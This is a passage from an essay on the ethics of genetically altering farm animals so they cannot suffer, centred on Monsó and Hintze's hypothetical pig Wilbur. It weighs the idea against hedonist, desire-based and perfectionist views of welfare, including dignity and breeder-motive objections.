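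The breeding company PIC has engineered pigs to resist porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome, a viral disease that kills piglets and makes sows miscarry. It removed part of a protein that the virus uses to enter the pigs' cells, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the pigs for food production in April 2025.

Nearly every theory of welfare can support such changes. A hornless calf avoids a painful procedure and can still run, play and mind being hurt, although some people think that horns matter to cattle. A pig that resists one virus can still be bored, lame or afraid. Shriver's proposal is much harder to carry out, because each of these edits changes a single well-understood trait, while suffering depends on many brain systems that also help an animal learn and act. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* pointed out that the changes Shriver described had been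 tested only in mice, and that extending them to pigs or cows might produce many failed animals, some of which would suffer badly. A full assessment would have to include that suffering. Monsó and Hintze say that the technology to remove all of an animal's unpleasant feelings doesn't exist.

### Wilbur's pleasures

Monsó and Hintze ask what such an animal would lose. They imagine a pig called Wilbur, whom engineers altered as an embryo so that he never feels pain as unpleasant and is never afraid, angry, bored, sad or frustrated. To avoid the non-identity problem, they assume that the same pig would otherwise have had these feelings. They also assume he can still detect injuries and learn to avoid them.

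They agree that Wilbur would be better off than ordinary pigs on intensive farms are now, and that the change might even turn a life not worth living into one worth living. But they think it would prevent him from ever having a good life, so farmers should change the farm instead of the pig.

Wilbur might lose some of his pleasures along with his suffering. Hintze has suggested that animals need an occasional bad experience to feel the full benefit of good ones, just as a meal is more enjoyable after hunger. However, Monsó and Hintze acknowledge that some psychologists think pleasant and unpleasant feelings are independent. And even if pleasure does depend on contrast, a neutral hour might provide enough.

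A hedonist also needs to know how much pleasure Wilbur would lose. The table compares him with an ordinary pig in the same surroundings, using invented daily averages.

| Pig | Crowded shed | Good farm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pig | 1 of pleasure − 6 of suffering = −5 | 6 of pleasure − 2 of suffering = +4 |
| Wilbur, if he keeps all his pleasure | +1 | +6 |
| Wilbur, if he loses half his pleasure | +0.5 | +3 |

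On these figures, the alteration benefits Wilbur in the shed either way. On the good farm, it harms him only if he loses more than a third of his pleasure. Monsó and Hintze argue that an ordinary pig in better surroundings could have a better life than Wilbur has on an intensive farm. That is true here too (+4 against +1), but the comparison changes both the pig and the farm. To show that the alteration itself is bad for Wilbur, they need to compare him with an ordinary pig on the same good farm.

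Monsó and Hintze suggest that Wilbur could never experience flow, the pleasure of complete absorption in a skilled activity, such as climbing or playing an instrument. Flow occurs when a task matches one's skill, since easier tasks are boring and harder ones cause anxiety. A cow that eats the grass in front of her isn't in flow, because grazing doesn't challenge her. Monsó and Hintze speculate that a task is a challenge only if it could cause an unpleasant feeling, such as frustration at failing. If so, an animal that can't have such feelings can't experience flow.

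But a task's difficulty depends on how likely the animal is to fail, not on how failure feels. Suppose Wilbur has a puzzle box that he opens on about half his attempts. It challenges his skill even if he doesn't mind the failures. He may also want to open it, because wanting something doesn't require disliking its absence. He might lack a reason to keep trying after several failures, but frustration can also make people give up. Researchers could give ordinary pigs a drug that reduces anxiety and see whether they spend more or less time on a puzzle before giving up. This would help test the idea, although scientists have only recently begun to discuss flow in animals and would first need a way to recognise it.

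### Wilbur's relationships and choices

Monsó and Hintze think that Wilbur's relationships would be superficial. They argue that if he feels only good or neutral in the company of other pigs, one companion is as good as another. He couldn't grieve for a dead companion or make up with one after a quarrel. They also argue that he couldn't be loyal to other pigs, because loyalty means something only if the others could feel let down by him.

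The claim about companions doesn't quite follow, because Wilbur could still enjoy one pig's company more than another's and seek out that pig. Grief is a harder case. Shriver welcomes the possibility that altered cows might no longer be distressed when farmers take their calves. Monsó and Hintze reply that a mother's love that causes no grief at separation has lost something essential. They may be right about love, but the grief could still be bad for the cow. Her capacity for grief may be part of an attachment that is good for both her and her calf if they stay together, but on a farm that takes every calf at birth, it brings her distress and almost no relationship.

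The best evidence concerns how animals care for one another. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats were much less likely to free a trapped companion after receiving a drug that reduces anxiety. They still opened a similar container to get chocolate, so the drug hadn't just made them sleepy. Rats seem to help partly because another rat's distress distresses them. Shriver himself cites evidence that damage to the anterior cingulate makes mother mammals stop responding to their young.

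These findings come from animals that developed with ordinary emotions, so they don't prove that Wilbur wouldn't help. He might learn to enjoy it. If his companions couldn't suffer either, they would need less comforting, but they could still be in danger. A sow that doesn't respond to the cries of a piglet trapped under her may crush it, whether or not the piglet feels distress. Loss of care could therefore harm others even if it didn't change how the sow felt.

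Wilbur might also do less, because boredom makes animals explore and discomfort makes them move, and he would feel neither. Monsó and Hintze add that he couldn't improve his skills without unpleasant feedback, yet they already assume that he can learn to avoid injury without finding it unpleasant. If he can learn from a painless injury, it is unclear why he couldn't learn from a painless mistake. They could reply that he could learn but wouldn't be motivated to. But wanting and enjoying depend on separate brain processes, which suggests that he might still be motivated by things he wants, such as food buried in the soil.

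The loss of meaning follows from the other losses. Monsó and Hintze adopt Purves and Delon's account, which ties meaning to valuable contributions, so if Wilbur cares less and does less, he will contribute less of value. But his life would still have some meaning if he fed a litter or warned other pigs of a fire. Whether that meaning would benefit him is a separate question.

Monsó and Hintze include two less familiar goods. One is individuality, since pigs differ partly in that some are grumpy when hungry and others are easily bored. But altered pigs could still differ in what they enjoy, and it isn't obvious that being unlike other pigs is good for a pig. The other is political participation, an animal's ability to influence how people treat it, for instance by resisting or escaping, which a pig that never objects to anything can't do. For a hedonist, protest is useful because it reveals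 suffering, and Wilbur doesn't suffer. But if he could be missing something without suffering, his behaviour wouldn't reveal it.

Monsó and Hintze show that removing suffering could also remove other things that may matter, most plausibly care and some forms of attachment, but they don't show that it would rule out a good life. For that, each loss would have to be larger and more certain than the evidence suggests, and the lost goods would have to outweigh a lifetime without suffering.

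### Integrity, disability and dignity

Some critics object to disenhancement even if the animal loses nothing it would care about. They think that an animal has an integrity, or wholeness, which people violate when they remove capacities typical of its species, and that a blind hen is therefore incomplete as a hen even if she is content.

Gibson, in *If one is genuinely concerned with the welfare of non-human animals*, reports Thompson's reply that this objection confuses a kind of animal with its members. The species can't suffer, and the individual hens that exist are better off if the change reduces their suffering. This is a good reply to someone concerned only with the species, but a perfectionist is concerned with the individual hen and can say that her life goes less well because she can't see.

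Gibson argues that removing an animal's ability to feel pain disables it, and that disability is bad in itself. People born unable to feel pain often bite their tongues, break bones and develop ulcers without noticing. Gibson thinks they suffer terribly even though they feel no pain. She also imagines Martians who feel no pain and can regrow their limbs. It would still seem abhorrent for them to maim one another, so confinement and injury may be bad for conscious beings regardless of what those beings feel.

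A hedonist can explain much of this. An injury that doesn't hurt can still prevent someone from walking, eating or living long, and so deprive them of pleasure. In the Martians' case, we may be objecting to the contempt they show for one another. *Painless Meat and Anthropomorphic Objections* (2009) goes further, arguing that bodily harm matters to people because they have larger goals and projects, but that the well-being of "lower" animals is probably just a matter of how they feel. Even on that view, a painless broken leg matters to a pig if it keeps the pig from things it would enjoy.

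Switzerland's constitution requires lawmakers to take account of the dignity of living beings when they regulate genetic engineering. The country's Animal Welfare Act defines an animal's dignity as its inherent worth, and people fail to respect it if they burden the animal without a sufficiently important reason. Pain and fear are burdens, but so are humiliation, major interference with an animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive use of it as an instrument.

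Breeding blind hens could therefore raise a question of dignity even if the hens felt fine. But dignity isn't an absolute bar, because the law requires people to weigh the burden against the reasons for it. Someone might argue that the hens themselves would benefit from less pecking. An opponent could reply that farmers can reduce pecking in other ways, and that the main purpose of breeding blind hens is cheaper eggs.

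Hedonists doubt that dignity makes an animal's life any better for the animal, because a hen can't feel humiliated by her blindness. *The dignity of diminished animals* (2017) also rejects the appeal to dignity, but tries to explain why disenhancement seems wrong. It argues that the capacities typical of a species are only a rough guide to welfare. Animals that lack them usually fare badly, but the guide fails for animals engineered to do well without them. The paper suggests that past injustice towards animals may be a better explanation. This might mean that people who have bred animals into poor health owe them something better than another alteration that suits the farm.

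### The breeder's character

The objection may be to the people who would do the engineering. Racine quotes Thompson's suggestion that the project shows "the vices of pride, or arrogance, of coldness, and of calculating venality". He compares it to offering factory workers aspirin instead of better working conditions. The aspirin may help their headaches, but we would think badly of an owner who could fix the ventilation and handed out pills instead. We might judge the large companies that set the terms of competition more harshly than a small owner who can't afford the repairs.

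The philosopher Adam Henschke argues that disenhancement makes sense only as a way for companies to increase profits and avoid criticism. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* replies that not everyone who works on the project need share the company's motive. An animal scientist may want to reduce suffering and know that the company will pay only for changes that keep it profitable. Her employer's motives limit her options, but she still chooses among them in order to reduce suffering.

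*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* argues that disenhancement leaves the oppression of farmed animals in place and threatens meaningful relationships between farmers and their animals. A farmer has to pay attention to a cow to notice when she is frightened, and can more easily treat her as equipment if nothing frightens her.

A hedonist can accept that the companies are greedy and the farmers inattentive without changing their view of the animal's life. The same edit would make a pig feel the same whether a kind scientist or a greedy one designed it. Bad motives may predict further harm, for instance if a company next engineers animals to produce more in ways that damage their health. Otherwise, the objection to bad motives is about how people treat animals, not how well the animals fare. This objection probably best explains the common reaction to blind hens, because it applies even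 if the hens are happy.

### Four engineered animals

Engineers could try to make confinement harmless by producing an animal that can't suffer, one that enjoys confinement, one that wants to be eaten, or one with no experience at all.

| Animal | Hedonism | Desire theory | Perfectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot suffer | Never badly off, but well off only if it has enough pleasure | Depends on what it still wants and gets | Worse off if it uses fewer capacities |
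| Enjoys confinement | Well off | Well off if it wants nothing more | Badly off, unless its altered nature sets the standard |
| Wants to be eaten | Depends on how its life feels | Slaughter satisfies one desire but prevents others | Depends on how it lives before slaughter |
| Has no experience | Neither well nor badly off | Neither, because it wants nothing | Neither, if only conscious beings have welfare |

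An animal that can't suffer doesn't necessarily have a good life. Wilbur might feel almost nothing all day in a bare pen. His average would be close to zero, which is much better than −5 but still isn't happiness.

The animal that enjoys confinement would gain more from living in the shed, and Rollin would accept it. It keeps its other feelings, so it could still avoid injury, care for its young and be afraid of a dog, and it might have a richer life than Wilbur. But its tastes would suit only one kind of place, so if the farm closed and a sanctuary took it in, it might be miserable in a field that an ordinary pig would love. A perfectionist will also ask, as with the torpid tigers, why the breeder's choice should decide what is good for the animal.

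In Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* series, a large cow-like animal that wants to be eaten comes to a restaurant table, recommends parts of its own body and says it has been overfeeding itself for months. Arthur Dent, a visitor from Earth, is horrified and asks for a salad. His companion points out that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

Simple desire theory seems to support the companion, because the creature has a strong, informed wish to be eaten and killing it for food fulfils that wish. But the creature also loses the chance to satisfy any later desires. For a hedonist, the wish matters only because the creature takes pleasure in the prospect of being eaten, and that pleasure may not make up for the years of life it loses. Its consent is also doubtful, because somebody bred it to consent. We would not accept raising a child to want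 to die for other people's dinner, however sincerely the child agreed.

Adams's creature can talk and understands what will happen to it. A real cow has no concept of being eaten, so engineers couldn't make her want it. At most they could produce a cow that walks eagerly into the slaughterhouse, perhaps because she likes the smell. That would benefit her by sparing her fear, but she would not have agreed to die.

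An animal with no experience avoids these problems because nothing can be good or bad for it. In *Should We Genetically “Disenhance” Animals on Factory Farms to Improve Their “Welfare”?*, United Poultry Concerns, a group that campaigns for chickens, recalls an engineer's 1990s prediction that egg farms would one day look like huge banks of the life-support machines used for brain-dead people. Gibson asks whether we would accept medical experiments on humans without functioning brains. If not, and if species makes no moral difference, we should reject insentient livestock too. But we may object to the human case because of the person's family or because we fear where it would lead, and these concerns apply less clearly to chickens.

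For a hedonist, replacing a suffering chicken with an insentient one raises welfare from below zero to zero, but replacing a happy chicken with an insentient one removes a good life. Growing meat from cells also avoids suffering, and it does not require a body that resembles a hen. Shriver prefers it to his own proposal because it removes any doubt about whether an animal is suffering. That doubt would be hard to remove with living birds, since a chicken engineered not to feel distress could look exactly like one that feels distress but has been engineered not to show it.
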